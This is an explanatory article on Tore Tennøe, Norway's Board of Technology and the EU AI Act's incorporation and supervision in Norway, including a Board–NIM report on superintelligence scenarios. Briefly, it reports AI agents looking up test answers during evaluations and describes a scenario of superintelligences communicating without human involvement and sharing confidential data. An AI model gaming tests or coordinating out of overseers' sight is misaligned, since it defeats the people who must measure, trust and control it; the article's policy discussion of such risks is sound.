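# Tore Tennøe on AI regulation and the EU AI Act in Norway

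## Tennøe, the Board of Technology and the EU AI Act's route into Norwegian law

Tore Tennøe is the director of the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), a public body that advises the Storting, Norway's parliament, on new technology. He mainly argues that artificial intelligence poses a problem for democracy, and that dealing with it takes political action as well as technical knowledge. In December 2025, he and Kai Spurkland, director of the Norwegian National Human Rights Institution (NIM), made this case in their foreword to a joint report (NIM and Teknologirådet, 2025). They called the responsible development and use of powerful AI systems a pressing democratic challenge. The report contains scenarios for 2030 in which companies, states, a global partnership or a mix of actors control superintelligence (machine intelligence that exceeds human ability in almost all relevant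 fields), and compares what happens to human rights in each.

Tennøe's slides for a talk, *Generativ kunstig intelligens og offentlig sektor*, cover both the benefits and the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. He wrote that the public sector might gain faster and better paperwork, and decision support that would let more staff make expert assessments, at a time when the number of Norwegians over 80 is set to double by 2040. The risks he listed were systems that make things up, that discriminate because they were trained on historical data that are not Norwegian, and that may have goals and values other than ours.

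### The Board and its mandate

The Norwegian government set up the Board in 1999, after an initiative from the Storting. Parliament wanted a body for technology assessment, the study of what new technologies may do to society, and took the Danish Board of Technology as its model. Members of parliament cannot sit on the Board, on the principle, as EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* puts it, "that one should not give advice to oneself". (EPTA is the European network of such bodies.)

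The Board's statutes, laid down by royal resolution on 17 November 2000, make it an independent advisory body with five tasks: identify and debate major technological challenges, follow technology assessment abroad, stimulate public debate, start studies of what technology may mean for society and the individual, and pass the results on to the Storting, other authorities and the public. Tennøe evidently takes engaging the public seriously. "My slogan is: don't be boring!" he told the Rathenau Instituut, the Board's Dutch sister institute, in its *Our foreign partners*.

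The government appoints the board's 15 members for four-year terms, and each can be reappointed once. They come from technology, academia, business and civic life. The current term runs from 2025 to 2028, according to *Siri Bromander appointed to The Norwegian Board of Technology*, a notice from the security company mnemonic, whose head of research is a member. The members normally meet five times a year and decide the main direction of the board's work. Tennøe leads the secretariat in Oslo, which runs the projects and had eight permanent staff when Teknologirådet (2025) published its annual report for 2024.

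The Board is independent in that it chooses its own questions and methods, but it relies on state funding. Of the NOK 13.1 million it received in 2024, NOK 13.0 million came through the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot license or inspect AI systems or fine anybody, and any influence it has depends on politicians listening. It has good access to them, since it acts as secretariat for the Storting's technology group, a forum for members of parliament, and its staff gave 86 talks in 2024.

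The division of labour also affects how much of the Board's output counts as Tennøe's own opinion. For its 2024 report on generative AI in Norway, for example, the Board appointed a group of seven outside experts. The report recommended twelve measures in three areas: socially useful innovation, AI infrastructure in Norway and digital resilience. Tennøe led the secretariat behind that work, but the recommendations don't represent his own opinion in the same way as an opinion piece under his name.

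In its strategy for 2024–2027, the Board chose to act as a "radar" for regulation and new policy, among other roles. The EU AI Act is the largest piece of regulation it is tracking.

### What the Act requires, and from when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets stricter requirements for AI systems that pose greater risks. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) lists the four risk levels with examples. The Act bans systems of unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their conduct. High-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, must meet strict requirements for testing, documentation and follow-up. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must make it clear to users that they are dealing with AI. Minimal-risk systems, such as spell-checkers, have no specific requirements.

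The law firm BAHR explains in *The EU AI Act*, its guide for Norwegian asset managers, that a system in a sensitive field is not classed as high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task or double-checks a human decision without replacing it. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

Providers of general-purpose models, the large models that other firms build into their own products, have separate duties. They must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to the firms that build on it, and comply with copyright rules. Further rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which are those with especially high-impact capabilities and any others that the European Commission designates.

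The requirements take effect in stages, and the EU changed the timetable in 2026. Its legislators adopted a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to *AI-omnibus*, a briefing from the Danish business federation Dansk Industri, those rules were postponed because the technical standards and guidance that companies needed to comply were not ready. The dates in the EU are now as follows.

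| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable-risk systems; duty to ensure that staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and some published text |
| December 2026 | Postponed requirement to watermark AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and education |
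| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under EU safety law, such as lifts and machinery |

According to BAHR, the transparency article as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that are new on the market from that day, so the extra months for watermarking seem to benefit only older systems. The omnibus also added bans on certain manipulated content and eased the requirements for some mid-sized companies. It did not change which activities count as high-risk.

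### How an EU regulation becomes Norwegian law

An EU regulation applies directly in member states. Norway is outside the EU but takes part in the single market through the EEA Agreement, which extends the market and its laws to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A regulation reaches Norway only through incorporation, a joint decision to add it to the agreement. Readers can follow the steps in *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation. The page reproduces the Norwegian ministry's December 2024 memo on the AI Act.

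The EEA states begin by assessing whether the law falls within the EEA Agreement. The Commission did not originally mark its proposal for the AI Act as relevant to the EEA, but the EU Council did so in December 2022. A Norwegian government working group also found the Act relevant in autumn 2023, except in fields that the agreement does not cover, such as police cooperation, border control and security policy. The exception matters because one of the Act's best-known bans concerns real-time face recognition by the police in public places. The ministry started from the view that provisions on law enforcement fall outside the agreement, but left open whether they might bind Norway through the Schengen cooperation on borders and policing.

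The EEA states next negotiate adaptation texts with the EU. Norway must take over a regulation as it stands except for changes made in these texts, which go into a decision of the EEA Joint Committee, where the two sides meet. Because the AI Act requires new Norwegian legislation and affects budgets and public administration, Norway will accept that decision only with a reservation under Article 103 of the EEA Agreement, which means that the Storting must consent before the decision binds Norway. Norway also needs a statute to make the Act apply as Norwegian law, which is the purpose of the Norwegian AI bill (KI-loven).

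The hardest adaptation concerns general-purpose models. In the EU, the Commission has exclusive power, through its AI Office, to supervise the providers of these models and enforce the rules against them. The EEA Agreement does not normally give the Commission this kind of authority over companies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The EFTA Surveillance Authority usually supervises them instead, which makes it the natural candidate here. The ministry's memo concluded only that the Commission's powers would require an adaptation text, and it named no body to exercise them. The matter was still unsettled in August 2026, when the Norwegian government was waiting for the outcome of negotiations on adaptations.

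The EEA states have many practical details to agree on. For example, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. According to another memo at Europalov, the experts must declare their interests and protect trade secrets, the provider may submit reasoned comments on the people chosen, and the Commission can withdraw an appointment if serious doubts arise about an expert's independence. If the provider is based in Oslo, it must be clear who appoints the experts and who considers the provider's objections. A company that sells its model in the EU will answer to the Commission there whatever the EEA states negotiate, so the open question is supervision on the EEA side of the market.

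### The Norwegian bill, from 2025 to December 2026

The government first planned to keep pace with the EU. In a press release of 26 March 2025, *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, the Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance, Karianne Tung, said that Norway was "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU". The law was to take effect from late summer 2026, with the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) coordinating supervision. The ministry sent a draft out for consultation on 30 June 2025 and received close to 150 responses.

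Norway still had no AI law in late summer 2026. Tung emailed a new schedule to the news agency NTB, whose report Digi.no published on 2 August. The government would hold another consultation in autumn 2026, this time on the changes that followed from the EU's simplification package, and aimed to put a bill before the Storting in spring 2027. Tung added that progress depended on the negotiations with the EU over adaptations and incorporation. BAHR considers it unlikely that the law will be in force before mid-2027.

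The autumn consultation went ahead under a new minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, who had taken over the digitalisation portfolio by mid-September. By then the commentator Haraldsen (2026), in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*, was already urging him to make a new national AI strategy his first task. The consultation opened on 30 October, as Teige (2026) reported five days later in the newsletter article *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*. It does not itself change any rules in Norway. Micaelsen said the EU's changes would help business by simplifying requirements and giving companies more opportunity to test new products.

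The Act appears to be still outside the EEA Agreement in December 2026. In June, the Storting's EU and EEA newsletter still described the timing of incorporation as unclear, according to Digi.no. BAHR wrote after the transparency duties began in August that incorporation had not happened, and no later announcement of a Joint Committee decision has surfaced. This contrasts with the ministry's memo of two years earlier, which said Norway was to give priority to rapid implementation so that its rules would not diverge from the EU's.

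The gap between EU and Norwegian law varies by rule. The bans, the duties on model providers and the transparency duties already apply in the EU, but Norway has no equivalent rules in force under the Act. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so a Norwegian law in force by the autumn of 2027 would still precede the first of them, which takes effect that December.

### A worked example: one chatbot in Norway and in the EU

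Suppose a furniture shop in Bergen orders a customer-service chatbot from a software supplier, gives it the shop's own name and opens it in September 2026 to customers in Norway only. The Act's transparency duties, which have applied in the EU since 2 August, do not require the shop to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Norway has not incorporated the Act, and nobody uses the chatbot's answers in the EU. But as Tung pointed out in August, the data protection rules, the penal code and the copyright act apply to AI as to anything else. If the chatbot stores names and addresses, the shop needs a lawful basis for storing them.

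In October the shop starts delivering to Sweden, and Swedish customers begin to use the chatbot. The Act now applies to the chatbot, because it covers companies outside the EU when people use their system's output in the EU. The shop needs no Swedish office or subsidiary to be covered.

Under the Act, the shop's duties depend on whether it is a provider, which puts a system into service under its own name, or a deployer, which uses somebody else's system in its work. BAHR warns that a company that orders a custom chatbot and runs it under its own brand can easily become the provider, which has heavier duties. As provider, the shop must make sure that Swedish customers learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It must also mark the chatbot's output in a machine-readable form, and it probably cannot count on the extra time until December to do so, because the system came onto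 the EU market after 2 August. If the shop had used a supplier's chatbot under the supplier's name, the supplier would have been mainly responsible for the notice. A breach of the transparency duties can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The shop could show the notice only to Swedish visitors, but showing it to everyone is probably cheaper. If it does that, a customer in Bergen benefits from a rule that Norway has not yet adopted. A firm that sells only in Norway has no such incentive to show the notice, and its customers will have no right to it under the Act until the Norwegian law takes effect.

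## Tennøe on regulation and supervision, and the replies from government and industry

Tennøe's most direct public advice on the EU AI Act takes up part of one slide in his 2024 presentation on generative AI in the public sector. He recommended that Norway embrace the Act ("Omfavne AI Act") and set strict requirements for high-risk AI in education, welfare services, working life, the justice system and migration. Under that heading he listed human oversight, logs of how people use a system and an assessment of the harm it could do. Little else has surfaced in which he discusses the Act itself, nor has any response from the Board to the 2025 consultation on the Norwegian AI bill. *Norge trenger teknologiråd* (Tennøe, 2026), his defence of the Board in the technology newspaper Digi on 30 October, was about data centres. Other people have done most of the public arguing over who should supervise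 the Act and how closely Norway should copy it.

The advice came at the end of a talk that made large claims for the technology. Tennøe cited figures from the consultancy BCG of 25 per cent faster work and 40 per cent higher quality. He also suggested that decision support could let nurses do some of the work of doctors, and raised the idea of a social security chatbot. Next to the forecast for Norwegians over 80, he noted 1.5 per cent "or" 155,000 full-time posts in the public sector. This seems to mean that the state must either raise productivity by 1.5 per cent or fill 155,000 more posts. He gave no figures for case handling in a Norwegian agency, where a mistake can leave somebody without an income.

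The problem on Tennøe's list most relevant to supervision is that AI is hard to explain. He wrote that nobody fully understands how it works and that OpenAI is closed. A Norwegian agency must normally give reasons when it turns down an application, but a caseworker who relied on a model may be unable to reconstruct them. Tennøe proposed a "problem solver" for the public sector that would get people to agree on uncertainty and risk, for example on when a bot at Nav, the welfare administration, is reliable enough. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no error rate, so somebody has to judge what is appropriate for a benefit claim.

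For many high-risk systems, the developer makes that judgement first. It checks its own product against the requirements and then attaches the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. In *KI*, slides he presented for the Board, apparently in 2023, Joakim Valevatn asked whether this self-certification was sufficient and whether the draft Act put too much responsibility on developers. He did not answer either question.

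Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2025), came closer to an answer in the consultation on the AI bill. The Ombud called the law a major step forward that could help prevent and uncover discriminatory uses of AI, but feared that supervision of high-risk systems was too weak for a law that relies so much on self-certification. It saw Article 6(3), which exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, as the greatest weakness because providers themselves decide whether their systems qualify. A supervisor could test this fear by checking how many of a sample of exempted systems should have been classed as high-risk. This would require staff who understand both the law and the systems.

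### Choosing a supervisor

The government asked DFØ, its Agency for Public and Financial Management, to recommend who should enforce the Act in Norway. DFØ's *Governance structure for the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) starts from a two-level model. At least 12 existing bodies, including the Maritime Authority and the Medical Products Agency, would check AI in their own sectors. One coordinating market surveillance authority would deal with the EU, help the other bodies and handle cases that no other body covers. DFØ considered three existing agencies for this role, and also considered creating a new one.

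Datatilsynet, the data protection authority, had long experience of enforcing EU law. Since 2021 it had also run a regulatory sandbox, in which organisations develop AI systems with its guidance. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, have since studied the roles regulators take on in this sandbox. But Datatilsynet had only about 60 full-time posts and described itself as chronically short of resources. It also had little experience of product safety law, which is what the AI Act mostly is.

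DFØ gave most weight to a different objection, that companies would not see Datatilsynet as neutral. People in industry, the health sector and other public bodies had questioned whether an agency known for defending privacy could weigh it fairly against innovation. This is the weakest part of DFØ's reasoning, because it concerns Datatilsynet's reputation and DFØ wrote that the doubts might or might not be justified. DFØ also acknowledged that the Act names data protection authorities as possible supervisors of AI in policing, border control and justice, so the EU's legislators evidently saw no conflict there.

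The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) was the largest candidate, with about 380 employees, and knew the most about AI in public administration. But it also builds and runs digital services for the whole public sector, so it would be subject to the rules it was enforcing once those services contained AI. Norway had earlier split off petroleum safety and civil aviation supervision into separate bodies to avoid this kind of conflict. Denmark accepted the risk and chose its Agency for Digital Government, although that agency already did more supervisory work than Digdir.

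DFØ chose Nkom, the communications authority, because it already does similar work. Nkom checks that radio and network equipment on sale has the right tests, documents and labels, under the same EU framework for product rules that the AI Act builds on. DFØ expected that Nkom could start supervising as soon as the function was set up, whereas the other two agencies would have to acquire more of the necessary expertise.

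A new body, like the one Spain has set up, could have been designed around the Act and would have had no older duties. DFØ advised against this because nobody knew how much work there would be or which skills it would require. A new agency would also be expensive and slow to build, compete for scarce specialists, and set off a political argument over where in Norway to put it. DFØ considered none of the four options ideal, so it wanted the government to reassess the arrangement after perhaps three to five years and consider then whether to gather AI supervision in one place.

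For most of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, the Act does not specify which national body should supervise. DFØ took no position on how to divide them up, since it wanted the main structure settled first. Education is on the list, which would cover a municipality that buys software to grade pupils' tests. DFØ mentioned the Directorate of Education as a possible supervisor. Otherwise the job could fall to Nkom, which by DFØ's account has limited experience of guiding local government. The list also includes all five fields in which Tennøe's slide calls for strict requirements, so DFØ's advice is least specific in those fields.

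The Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), also wanted the supervisor and the appeals body to be independent. In 2024 Nkom took instructions from its ministry on everything except market regulation. The ministry also heard appeals against Nkom's decisions, though a bill then before the Storting would create a separate appeals board. DFØ preferred moderate independence, arguing that a ministry may need to redirect supervision as the technology changes. Moderate independence is reasonable when Nkom inspects private companies, but harder to defend when the system it inspects belongs to the state, as a Nav bot would.

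### Nkom's capacity

In the consultation, Nav's *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025) backed most of the bill, including broad powers for the government to add details by regulation as experience grows. TEK Norge, a technology trade association, supported the choice of Nkom.

It is less clear whether Nkom has the staff for the job. In *Norges KI-tilsyn*, a presentation on Nkom's new role, Nicolay Eckhoff listed supervision, guidance, coordination with the sector authorities and contact with the European Commission among its tasks. He also said that Nkom needs resources over the long term and that AI specialists are hard to recruit. Nkom had 170 employees in 2024, but no figure was found for the staff or money it has set aside for AI.

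Ninety per cent of those employees worked in Lillesand, a small town on the south coast, where DFØ thought recruitment might take longer than in more central places. Nkom had also just become responsible for supervising data centres, and was a candidate to coordinate enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. DFØ warned that taking on several new tasks at once could strain Nkom's capacity. Five ministries together paid NOK 7 million for Datatilsynet's sandbox in 2023, which gives a rough sense of the cost, but a sandbox is only one part of what the AI Act requires.

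In a 2024 Datatilsynet survey cited by DFØ, 84 per cent of respondents thought the authorities should take an active part in regulating AI, but only 33 per cent believed the authorities were able to do so.

The number of inspections will at first be a poor measure of Nkom's capacity, because DFØ expected guidance to take up most of the early years, as it did at Datatilsynet after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Better evidence would be how many AI specialists Nkom hires and keeps, how quickly it answers the other supervisors, and whether it opens cases on its own initiative. The delay to the Norwegian law and the EU's postponement of the high-risk rules give Nkom more time to prepare, provided it receives the money before its duties begin.

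### Existing law during the delay

As minister, Karianne Tung responded to concern about the delay by pointing to the data protection rules and other existing laws that cover AI. Her argument has some force because Norwegian statutes are often technology-neutral, meaning they regulate what somebody does, whatever tool they use. The legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) gives public administration law, employment law, contract law and non-discrimination law as examples. An employer that wants to monitor staff with AI must comply with the limits on control measures in Chapter 9 of the Working Environment Act. An employer that rejects women because of their sex can't defend itself by saying that a program made the selection.

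By waiting, Norway has also avoided adopting the EU's original dates for high-risk systems and then having to amend a brand-new law when the EU postponed them.

But the older laws mostly help people who already suspect something is wrong. A job applicant who doesn't know that software sorted the applications has little reason to complain, and an authority that investigates may find that nobody kept a record of how the system worked. The Act's high-risk rules require the provider to test and document the system before selling it. DFØ also found a gap in expertise. Tung's argument depends on the authorities that enforce technology-neutral laws, but some of them said in interviews that the AI Act was less relevant to them, at least in the short term, and that there was little point in building up specialist knowledge of AI.

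Cases from 2026 and 2027 could test the argument. The delay will have done little harm if Datatilsynet, the Labour Inspection Authority and the bodies that hear discrimination complaints can establish what an AI system did and order a remedy, and more if complaints fail because the documentation doesn't exist. A lack of complaints would not be evidence either way, since many people would not know they had grounds for one.

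Technology-neutral law offers the least protection against the danger Tennøe raised, that AI may have goals and values different from ours. Hauglid (2026), in *KI-trusselen må møtes med samarbeid og konkurranse*, argued that the AI Act is also the wrong tool for catastrophic risks. He compared people who expect it to prevent an AI apocalypse to people who expect the rules on New Year's fireworks to prevent nuclear accidents. The comparison fits the Act's rules for recruitment software and chatbots, but it is less fair to the separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are aimed at the most capable systems. Norway has still not settled who would enforce those duties in Norway.

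The government has begun to treat such risks as a separate task. Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that in October the government was working on a new AI safety strategy, while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* that a month later the government was taking even the most extreme scenarios seriously, including technology that gets completely out of control.

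### Copying the Act or going further

Industry mainly asked that Norway add nothing to the EU's rules. TEK Norge argued that any departure from the EU text would raise costs and deter Norwegian and foreign investment. It wanted the bill's preparatory works and the official guidance to state that Norwegian examples and templates clarify the EU's criteria without extending them. The argument is strongest for a small company that hopes to sell across Europe, because it would have to pay for a second legal assessment before it had earned anything abroad. Næringslivets Sikkerhetsråd, a business security council with around 330 member companies, also stressed the burden on small and medium-sized firms.

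TEK Norge also asked Norway to keep to the EU's timetable. The government has already departed from it, which cuts costs for firms that sell only in Norway but leaves firms planning for both the Norwegian and EU markets unsure when the Norwegian rules will take effect.

Tekna, a union for 116,000 scientists, technologists and students, supported incorporation but urged the ministry to use its national discretion to strengthen the law where democracy and workers' rights were at stake (Tekna, 2025). It asked for human contact and human review, and for a supervisory role for the human rights institution NIM. Forbrukerrådet made a narrower proposal, a general ban on remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, and was especially concerned about commercial use.

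It is uncertain how much of this Norway could lawfully do. The ministry wrote that the Act leaves only limited room for national adaptation. Legal researchers at Universitetet i Oslo objected that the ministry had not assessed whether, and when, Norway may adopt rules that go further than the Act or restrict the use of AI systems. The answer probably differs by subject. For instance, Article 2(11) of the Act lets states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better, so Tekna has a stronger legal case there than it would if it wanted extra technical requirements for products.

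The legal assessment the Oslo researchers requested would therefore resolve part of the dispute. Resolving the economic part would require figures that neither side has supplied, such as a Norwegian start-up's compliance costs under the EU text alone and the extra cost of each proposed addition. If Norwegian AI companies move abroad or investors pull out, it would also matter whether they cite Norwegian rules or tax, capital and access to customers. Tennøe's slide is consistent with both sides' positions, since the Act already imposes strict requirements on high-risk AI.

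### Testing models or building them

Rules and supervision have limited effect if the country depends on models it neither made nor understands. In early 2026, the commentators Raabe and Sterri opened a debate about whether Norway should test the AI models it relies on. *Norway Shouldn't Just Test AI Models* (2026), a reply from NTNU's research centre NorwAI, argued that testing was too modest an aim. It said Norway should use its strong research groups, excellent registry data and high level of public trust to build specialised models with industry and the public sector.

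The argument for testing first is that Norwegians already use foreign models. Tests can show this year whether those models invent Norwegian legal provisions or treat applicants with foreign names worse. Building a Norwegian model takes longer, and it would also need testing because it could make things up too. An advantage of building a model is that whoever controls it can try to fix its faults, while someone testing a foreign company's model may only be able to report them or advise against using it.

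Tennøe recommended in 2024 that Norway build infrastructure for AI, including access to high-quality data, computing power and quality-assured language models. He did not specify who should make the models, so "quality-assured" could cover both approaches. Valevatn had asked more bluntly whether Norway needed a "GPT-NO". He noted that such a model could be explainable and accurate about Norwegian culture, but would require supercomputers and very rapid digitalisation.

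The two sides would learn more from a trial on real tasks than from further argument. Nav could give the same anonymised benefit cases to a specialised Norwegian model and to a leading foreign model with access to Norwegian law, and have experienced caseworkers grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. If the Norwegian model made clearly fewer serious errors at a cost the state could sustain, NorwAI's case would be strong for that kind of work. If the foreign model did equally well, the money would probably be better spent on testing, unless Norway wanted its own model for reasons of security or control.

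## Whether institutions can keep pace with AI

Testing foreign models and building Norwegian ones take time, and the Board has considered how much time there may be. Its fullest treatment of the question is its December 2025 report with NIM on superintelligence and human rights (Teknologirådet and NIM, 2025). Tennøe co-signed the foreword, on the democratic challenge of powerful AI, which is good evidence that he finds the matter urgent. The scenarios and detailed arguments should be attributed to the two institutions. Hanne Sofie Lindahl and Joakim Valevatn of the Board led the project with Cecilie Hellestveit, Vidar Strømme and Vetle Seierstad of NIM.

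### The argument about pace

Teknologirådet and NIM argue that AI's performance, its risks and the need to regulate it are growing faster than existing structures and legal frameworks can handle. Their main figures on performance come from METR, a research organisation that measures AI by how long a person would need for the tasks it can do. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 managed tasks of about 15 seconds. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about an hour, and the length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. As an example of the risks, they cite Anthropic's disclosure that Chinese hackers had used its models to attack companies and public bodies in Western countries without much human involvement.

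They also gave reasons to distrust test scores. A team led by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor ran more than 21,000 trials of nine AI agents and found that models that reasoned well could still do the job badly. Some agents looked up test answers online, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card.

The one-hour figure is out of date. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Extending METR's doubling rate from March 2025 gives about eight hours, so progress has at least kept up with the trend.

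AI's ability to complete long software tasks supports the claim about speed, but it does not amount to superintelligence in the Board's sense, since software is only one field.

The claim about institutions also has some support. In June 2026 a new UN scientific panel on AI warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm", according to the UN. Knudsen (2026) reported in *FN-rapport* that the panel found AI performance is improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it adequately.

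Norway's own AI law, which will probably come at least ten months late, is another example. At METR's doubling rate, the length of task that AI can handle nearly triples during such a delay. That is a bigger problem for rules on the most capable models than for a duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, which does not go out of date when the machine improves. Supervisors must understand what the most capable models can do, and Nkom already expects AI specialists to be hard to recruit.

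### Four scenarios for 2030

The scenarios differ in who controls superintelligence. All of them assume that gradual improvement leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves faster and faster, and that China and the United States lead the AI race. Teknologirådet and NIM chose control as the dividing line because human rights law places its duties on states, which pass the laws and run the courts. A powerful system that neither the state nor its citizens control does not fit this arrangement.

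In the first scenario, companies have control, and Norway buys superintelligent services from abroad. The results are impressive at first, with more efficient public services, shorter health queues and lower energy use. But the services run from foreign data centres, and the suppliers reveal little about their training data or how the systems reach decisions. When the authorities ask about an error, the companies reply that they deliver the technology as it is.

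Norway keeps its human rights duties in this scenario, but it can't control the systems it uses to fulfil them. The companies behind those systems have no direct human rights duties under international law. A patient wanting to challenge a decision might have to use the company's own complaints scheme, since Norwegian courts would have no jurisdiction over the superintelligence. People who can pay, or whose data are valuable, get the best services. Teknologirådet and NIM conclude that every human right would come under pressure.

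So far, the EU has retreated less than this scenario assumes. In the scenario, the EU's digital omnibus removed critical rules for high-risk systems under trade pressure from the United States and China, but the omnibus that the EU adopted only postponed them.

In the second scenario, states have control. Norway uses part of its oil fund to set up a national AI company and lets foreign technology companies use Norwegian data centres in return for advanced models and hardware. By 2030 a Norwegian superintelligence helps the government with budgets, emergency planning, energy policy and welfare. Citizens get better and cheaper health care, and the police can step in before somebody commits a serious crime.

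In this scenario, citizens can still hold the state responsible for their rights, which they could not do with a foreign company. But rivalry between national superintelligences gives the government reasons to expand surveillance and to set some human rights aside in an emergency. Power moves towards the ministries, the police and the military, which the Storting and the courts struggle to check. Norway has a new AI supervisor and an ethics council, yet people find it harder and harder to overrule the system's recommendations.

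In this scenario, global control comes only after a scare. American and Chinese intelligence services discover that their countries' superintelligences have begun communicating without human involvement. The systems then produce identical scientific breakthroughs using confidential data from both countries. The great powers agree to slow development, partly roll back the most advanced models and set up a World AI Control Panel. They also bar systems from changing their own code or taking control of military capabilities without human involvement. Norway appoints an AI ambassador, tries to mediate and works with its Nordic neighbours on a "social democratic superintelligence".

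Rights are best protected under global control, where Norwegians could complain, seek compensation and have an independent court review a decision. But protection would vary by region because the largest powers would dominate the negotiations and insist on their own values.

In the fourth scenario, nobody has control. Open and leaked models have spread to universities, companies, criminal networks and individuals. One open system develops an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and people in hidden online forums use the same model to make resistant bacteria. Norway has laws and safety regimes but can't enforce them. Wealthy people buy private protection, and trust in the state declines sharply. All human rights are at risk because no institution can uphold them.

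Teknologirådet and NIM draw six main conclusions about superintelligence. Protecting rights requires an accountable, legally bound actor in control of it. Rights weaken when power moves from states to companies, and national security and democratic freedom of action weaken when critical services depend on a commercially controlled system. State control, however, may make the state too powerful. Global cooperation becomes more important because individual states probably can't regulate superintelligence alone. Finally, keeping control of complex systems requires verifiability, dispersed power, openness and effective enforcement of existing and new laws.

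These conclusions are reasonable but general, with no deadline, budget or responsible authority. The preferred outcome is also demanding, because only the global control scenario leaves rights in roughly their present form, and it requires the United States and China to give up some of their lead.

### Slower change and the cost of hype

Teknologirådet and NIM included the views of people who expect much slower change. Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to earlier breakthroughs. They distinguish between developing a technology and using it, and argue that organisations face natural obstacles when they adopt AI, which makes the change easier to govern. Development also depends on energy, data centres, data and advanced chips, and a shortage of any of them could slow it. They think nobody has shown empirically that scaling can continue without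 limit or that self-improving systems will set off an intelligence explosion.

The tasks that AI models can finish have kept getting longer, at METR's pace or faster, since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025. This is evidence against slow development, but it does not settle whether self-improving systems will cause an intelligence explosion. Their argument that adoption will be slow holds up better. A model may finish a day's programming on its own, but Nav would still have to buy it, check how it treats applicants, train caseworkers and arrange for appeals. If they are right about adoption, Norwegian institutions have more time to prepare for AI in public services than for AI-driven cyberattacks, which can happen whether or not Norwegian agencies adopt AI.

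Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that the debate about superintelligence can distract from data security, copyright and the concentration of power. Teknologirådet and NIM partly agree, writing that stories of imminent superintelligence attract political attention and investment, but also exaggerate how mature the technology is and distract from current problems. By their account, technology companies use hype to win funding and influence, and critics use it to get their warnings across. If the Norwegian government produced plans for extreme risks on time while the AI bill was repeatedly delayed, that would be one sign of such a distraction, although the bill also depends on negotiations with the EU.

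In their account of the warnings, they wrongly credit the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, with the sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That sentence comes from a separate statement, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The distinction matters because a person can consider extinction a serious risk without supporting a pause.

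A greater limitation is that every scenario assumes superintelligence by 2030. Teknologirådet and NIM themselves cite a survey, published in 2024, in which 2,778 AI researchers put the chance of machines outperforming people at most kinds of task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. Progress since then may have made those dates too late. Even so, none of the scenarios describes AI that is far better than today's but short of superintelligence, which is the future that Norwegian agencies may most need to plan for. The scenarios explain how rights depend on who is in control, but they can't show whether institutions would cope with slower change.

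### The call for international control

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre addressed concerns about AI in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly warned about how fast it was developing. Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had reported losing control of their products, "we would have intervened" (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

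On 21 September, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a joint appeal, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable AI models at any given time. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal at its launch, according to a Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026). The supporters included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission.

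The leaders want companies to develop open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, which the appeal doesn't define.

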